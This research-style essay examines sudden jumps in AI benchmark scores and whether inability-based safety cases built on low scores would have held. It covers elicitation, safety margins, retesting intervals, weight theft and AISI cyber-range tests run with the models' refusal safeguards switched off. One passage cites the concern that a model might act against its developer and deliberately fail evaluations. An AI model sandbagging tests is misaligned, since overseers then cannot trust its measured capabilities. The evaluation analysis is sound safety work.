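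The same method would have been much less helpful before the jump. Suppose a forecaster in November 2024 knew only that a model with a capability of 1.97, the index's value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1%. A score of 50% would be about four years away with a slope of 2 and about two years away with a slope of 4, and one low score isn't enough to tell which slope is right. The actual wait was about 16 months. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them. Forecasts based on it would then tend to give dates that are too late.

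Indices seem to improve forecasts on more ordinary tests. Pimpale and colleagues tested several methods on past results from six benchmarks, using only earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. Forecasts based directly on release date had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using Elo ratings as an intermediate step reduced this to 9.5, and using an index of other benchmark scores reduced it to 8.2. The forecasts were short-range, some covering only two months.

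An index also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They suspect that Anthropic had concentrated more on programming. An index can show that models are improving while scores on a hard benchmark are still zero, but when those scores rise also depends on what developers train for.

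### False alarms and scores that stayed low

General ability rose a great deal between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, but ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 0% to 5%. During those four years, general progress did not mean that a jump on ARC-AGI-1 was imminent. BIG-Bench offers a broader comparison because its 204 tasks were collected before it was known how scores would change with model size. Performance improved smoothly on most of the tasks and jumped on only some.

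Repeated sampling can also make a weak model look close to mastering a benchmark. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a tiny open model, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. It solved 0.27% of them with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of the answers are short numbers, so lucky guesses probably explain much of the gain. On programming problems, where code has to pass tests, every Pythia model still scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

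A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if it can be identified. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98.4% of the MATH problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, but the best of the usual methods for choosing an answer got only 41.4% right. This gap matters less for formal proofs and for software with good tests, because a computer can check the answers.

Howe's experiments show how a warning sign can fail even when its link to the ability is well understood. In one artificial language, the early component that served as the warning sign was useful for another purpose, so it formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour at the same moment removed all ten false alarms. Nobody has comparable runs, with an ability deliberately blocked, for a large commercial model.

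Researchers can use FrontierMath Erdős to record the signals before they know the outcome. Its 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, were all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 3%, after solving two of them.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the model more attempts, often with larger budgets:

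| Conjecture number | Attempts | Successes | Cost of successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |

Across all its attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures, or 7%. Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so larger budgets probably mattered more than extra tries. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

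A more reliable or cheaper model could therefore reach 7% without solving any new problems, and nothing in the 172 failures suggests a much larger rise. But o1-preview's eight attempts at FrontierMath had looked similar shortly before o3. The Lean format could also hide progress, because a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before writing the formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget, which would be a better early signal than a few repeated attempts.

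### Signals before each rise

The table below lists the finer signal that came closest to a warning in each case. Lead time is the time from when the signal was published to when the higher score was published. Some benchmarks have two rows because different signals preceded different parts of the rise.

Later scores usually exceeded the level the signal had indicated, so these signals worked better as minimum estimates than as forecasts. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table leaves out benchmarks that stayed low.

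| Rise | Finer signal | Public beforehand? | Lead time | Did it indicate the size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2% to 14% | 4.8% when given the right files | Yes | 5 months | No, far too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, 33% to 72% | 56% on Lite with 250 attempts by a weaker model | Yes | 5 months | Partly, too low |
| FrontierMath, under 2% to 25% | 6% with eight attempts | Uncertain | Six weeks at most | No, far too low |
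| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, 29% to 50% | 57% solved by at least one model | Yes | About 5 months | Yes, on the original problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 13% to 31% | 19% solved by at least one model | Yes | About 3 months | No, too low |
| ARC-AGI-1, 5% to 76% | 50% with about 8,000 programs per puzzle | Yes | 6 months | Partly, too low |
| ARC-AGI-2, 3% to 38% | About one extra point from more computation | Yes | About 7 months | No, suggested almost no change |
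| ARC-AGI-3, 0.5% to 99.9% | 97% on one game with a different scaffold, but 0% on another | Yes | About 5 months | Only for one game |
| Olympiad proofs, under 5% to 83% of marks | Partial marks, which were also near zero | Yes | About 4 months | No |
| OSWorld, 5% to 38% from screenshots | 12% with a text description of the screen | Yes | 9 months | No, too low |
| Cybench, 17.5% to 76.5% | 44% of intermediate steps | Yes | 13 months | Partly, too low |
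| Humanity's Last Exam, 8% to 74% | Confidence ratings | Yes | 22 months | No |

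## What inability arguments built on these scores would have concluded

A developer about to release a model needs to know whether a score of 2% means the model is safe to release, and how long that conclusion will hold. Developers usually answer these questions with an inability argument based on the score.

### From a harm to a test score

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting over a given period. "Unlikely" might mean a probability below 0.1%. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. An inability argument based on the two papers has six parts: the harm, the proxy evaluation, the threshold, the elicitation, the safety margin and the period for which the claim holds.

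In the cyber template, each harm combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically skilled person with no security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, performing at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers examine the easiest scenarios first, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

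Goemans and colleagues suggest "capture the flag" exercises, such as those in Cybench, as the proxy. The threshold is the score an apprentice would earn, and the best way to find it is to give the exercises to people of different skill levels.

The testers then try to get the best performance they can. When the concern is sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, the scaffold and the extra training until more effort improves performance very little. They also want testers to watch public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench and Cybench, for methods they have missed.

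The safety margin is the gap in difficulty between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing the system on easier versions of the dangerous task and on the task's component steps. The argument covers a limited deployment period, and the developer has to reassess the system before extending that period. Goemans and colleagues add a procedure for revising the argument when new risks appear and another for taking the system offline quickly.

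If each of the argument's six parts has a 90% chance of being right, and they fail independently, the whole argument has a 53% chance of being right. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions assign probabilities. They also warn that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the system does badly on. Humanity's Last Exam would be a risky proxy because its organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer.

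Knowing how a system works can support a much firmer claim about what it cannot do than a test score can. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it cannot process audio. No one has a comparable understanding of why a model fails a FrontierMath problem.

### Tests, margins and retesting in developers' frameworks

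In August 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The benchmark's faulty items made models look less capable than they were, so a safety argument based on its scores could have understated the risk. With a hypothetical threshold of 25%, GPT-4o would have been below the threshold on the original items, where it scored 16%, but above it on the Verified ones, where it scored 33.2%.

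Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a similar method. The company decides what level of ability would make misuse possible, matches it to a score on a set of tests, and prepares safeguards based on forecasts of when models will reach that score. The plan assumes that general ability will not jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The benchmark jumps cast doubt on matching an ability to a score, but they don't refute the assumption about gradual growth, because a smooth gain in ability can still produce a sudden rise in a score.

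Frameworks give less detail about the size of the margin. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies relied explicitly on a "safety buffer" between the warning level and the dangerous one, and that OpenAI's did so implicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose developer may test more often, or move its alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The reviewers gave that framework 25% for its treatment of improvements made after training. They wanted to know which improvements and forecasts the developer had considered when deciding the buffer was wide enough.

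OpenAI said in 2024 that its Preparedness Framework required testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including during and after training. It gave as its reason that GPT-4's scores had varied widely between scaffolds. OpenAI later rewrote the framework, and according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new version specifies which safeguards a "High" level of ability triggers but gives no details of the tests. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

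Older industries treat this as continuous work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers develop a safety case for a safety-critical system from the start of a project until they decommission the system.

### Four hypothetical arguments

The arguments below are hypothetical. They use real scores but don't come from any developer's safety case. They are somewhat plausible because OpenAI's framework includes SWE-bench, and Clymer and colleagues list Chollet's 2019 work on measuring intelligence, which introduced ARC, among existing tests of dangerous capabilities.

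Each argument sets the threshold at 10%. "The model cannot do this" can then mean any of three things:

- **As tested:** this model scores below 10% with the scaffold and budget that the testers used.
- **However used:** this model would score below 10% under any reasonable elicitation.
- **Next models:** the models that follow will also score below 10%.

| Test and date | Best score | As tested | However used | Next models | First score above 10% |
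|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, October 2023 | 1.96%, Claude 2 | Held | Doubtful | Failed | 5 months, through a better scaffold |
| ARC-AGI-1, mid-2024 | 5%, GPT-4o | Held | Failed | Failed | About 1 month, same model used better |
| FrontierMath, November 2024 | Under 2%, six models | Held | Not refuted | Failed | 6 weeks, new model |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | Held | Unsettled | Failed | 4 months, new model |

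Devin was the first system to pass 10% on SWE-bench. SWE-agent's results with GPT-4 Turbo suggest that the claim failed because of a better scaffold rather than a better model. It is less clear whether Claude 2 could have passed 10% with SWE-agent. The scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 9.5 but Claude 3 Opus's by only 2.8. The first gain would have taken Claude 2 to about 19%, and the second to about 5%.

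The argument about GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 would have failed almost immediately, though four years of slow progress on the test would have made it look unusually safe. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and in June Greenblatt's sampling method raised its score far above the threshold. If only direct answers counted, the argument would have lasted until September, when ARC Prize published scores above 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

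FrontierMath supports the argument best. Nobody has shown that any of the six models could score above 10%, and o1-preview stayed below that even with eight attempts at each problem. The expensive version of o3 disproved the claim about later models. Among models on general sale, o3-mini scored just above 10% in early 2025, and GPT-5 scored well above it that August.

On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 passed the threshold in July 2026 with the official scaffold, so better models were enough to refute the claim. The evidence on whether better elicitation alone could refute such a claim is mixed for Claude Opus 4.6, because a different scaffold helped enormously on one game and not at all on another. GPT-5.6 Sol is a cleaner test. Its official score of 7.8% was just under the threshold, and within three weeks OpenAI reported 38.3% for the same model in a better scaffold.

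A low score on ARC-AGI-3 is also easy to misread. The benchmark penalizes extra actions, so a system could finish every level and still score below 10%. An argument from that score that the system "cannot play the games" would already be wrong when it was made.

A developer that retested every six months would have learned of the first crossing up to five months late. Retesting every three months would have cut the longest delay to about two months, but all four crossings would still have come between tests. But these benchmarks are well known because their scores jumped, so the waits are probably much shorter than on a typical hard benchmark.

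### How large a margin would have been enough

Suppose that 10% on some test marks the danger level and a model scores 2%. A fivefold gap looks comfortable. To compare it with gains that began from other scores, each score $P$ can be converted to log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Under the item response formula, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds of a correct answer, as long as the items are about equally difficult. Going from 2% to 10% adds 1.69 to the log-odds.

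SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 1.31% to 12.47%, a gain of 2.37 units. An equally good new scaffold would use up the whole margin and take the model in the example to 18%. The step from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus is a fair comparison for the effect of the next model. They scored 1.96% and 3.79% on SWE-bench with retrieval, a gain of 0.68 units. The two gains together would take the score from 2% to 30%, three times the danger level.

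To stay at or below 10% after both gains, the model would have to start at

$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} - 2.37 - 0.68 = -5.25,$$

which is a score of about 0.5%. The step from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus was a small one, though. The table keeps SWE-agent's gain and replaces the gain from the next model with larger ones.

| Source of the next-model gain | Gain in units | Highest safe starting score | Items needed to show it |
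|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, SWE-bench | 0.7 | 0.5% | about 570 |
| o1-preview to the released o3, FrontierMath | 1.7 | 0.2% | about 1,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 4.5 | 0.01% | about 25,000 |

The last column is the number of items a model would have to attempt, failing every one, to give 95% confidence that its true success rate is below the safe score. A benchmark the size of SWE-bench has enough items for the first two numbers but not the third. The ARC-AGI-3 row is only a rough guide because the score also depends on how many actions a system uses.

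A scaffold called Project Naptime produced a larger gain than SWE-agent. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of memory error on the CyberSecEval 2 test, but with Naptime it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. The single-attempt gain is 3.8 units of log-odds, enough to raise a score of 2% to 49%.

As Clymer and colleagues suggest, easier tests are a more practical way to establish a margin than very low scores on hard ones. If a second test's items were 3.05 units easier, the size of the two gains in the first example, a model at the danger level would score 70% on it, and a model with just enough margin would score 10%. The model in the example, which scored 2% on the hard test, would score 30%. A hundred items would be enough for the developer to see clearly that the margin was too small.

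### What retesting can and cannot catch

A defender of inability arguments can drop the claim about future models, because the developer decides on one model at a time. In all four replays, the low score was an accurate record of what that model did in the test. A developer that tests each new model before release will usually see the jump in scores. OpenAI, for example, tested o3 on FrontierMath four months before it released a version of the model.

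The proxy also has to be easier than the harmful task. Most SWE-bench issues take an experienced engineer less than an hour, so a model that fails nearly all of them, even with a good scaffold, is unlikely to carry out a software attack that takes experts weeks. Failing at FrontierMath is much weaker evidence that a model can't cause harm, because few harmful acts require research mathematics.

However, tasks that are easy for people may be hard for a model. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o solved only 5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each, but it could fix a third of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A more worrying example is Claude Opus 4.6, which solved nearly all of the Cybench hacking exercises in February 2026, given 30 attempts at each, and then scored 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Concluding from its score on those games that it could not hack would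 have been wrong from the start.

Testing every new model also misses new ways of using an old one. SWE-agent came out about five months after GPT-4 Turbo, Greenblatt's method about a month after GPT-4o, and OpenAI's better settings for GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of its release. The developer would have to monitor such discoveries and rerun the tests, as Goemans and colleagues propose. Their method would have detected SWE-agent, since SWE-bench is on their list of leaderboards to watch, but not a scaffold that an attacker kept private.

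Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a scheduled test can come too late. The dangerous ability may follow its warning sign so quickly that it arrives before the next test, or the same advance may produce both at once. They consider this especially serious for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because it could do harm inside the company before anyone decided whether to release it. Such a model might also fail the tests on purpose.

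The right interval between tests depends on the pace of progress, which is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If tasks become dangerous at four times the length that current models can manage, models would reach that point in 16 months on the first estimate and about nine on the second.

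All of these remedies assume that the developer can still withdraw the model. It can't once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or someone has stolen them. Other people can then keep adding better scaffolds, further training and more computation indefinitely, so the argument would need a margin that covers every later improvement. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that a determined state could already steal a leading model's weights. Even perfect security at one company would only delay outsiders' access to similar capabilities. AISI found in 2025 that models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on its cyber tests, and it has since measured smaller gaps.

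One objection to the replays is that a higher benchmark score need not mean a dangerous ability. No catastrophe followed when a system first solved more than 10% of SWE-bench. In each of the four cases, a prediction about a test failed, but the harm might still have been far off. However, the weak link between test and harm also makes it risky to rely on a low score. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a real attack may offer easier routes than the ones the testers thought of.

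### A simulated network that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, are much closer to an actual threat. A model has to plan an attack and carry out many connected steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but completed 16 steps on average.

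The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended range, and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. Security experts reviewed the design. AISI expected the range to remain difficult "for a lot longer" than it did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

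AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | $429 |
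| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | $168 |

A computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence.

An inability argument for GPT-5.6 Sol would have held up no better than the four hypothetical ones. The model failed as tested, but AISI says that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have been enough for it to succeed. A claim that the next models would also fail would have lasted about two months, until GPT-6 Astra appeared in September.

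For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but nobody monitoring it, and it was smaller than most company networks. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. So the successes don't show that GPT-6 Astra could break into a well-defended company from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, which makes its failure stronger evidence that the model, as tested, couldn't do the task.

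A zero on a single range can also be misleading. FrontierCyber is a set of challenges using real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. A developer with both sets of results could not have argued that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the relevant skills.

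OpenAI no longer makes an inability argument about cyberattacks for these models. Under its framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Its case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra depends on safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that developers would have to switch from inability arguments to safeguards once their systems crossed dangerous thresholds. According to Thesis9, only approved security specialists can use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, and OpenAI monitors their use.
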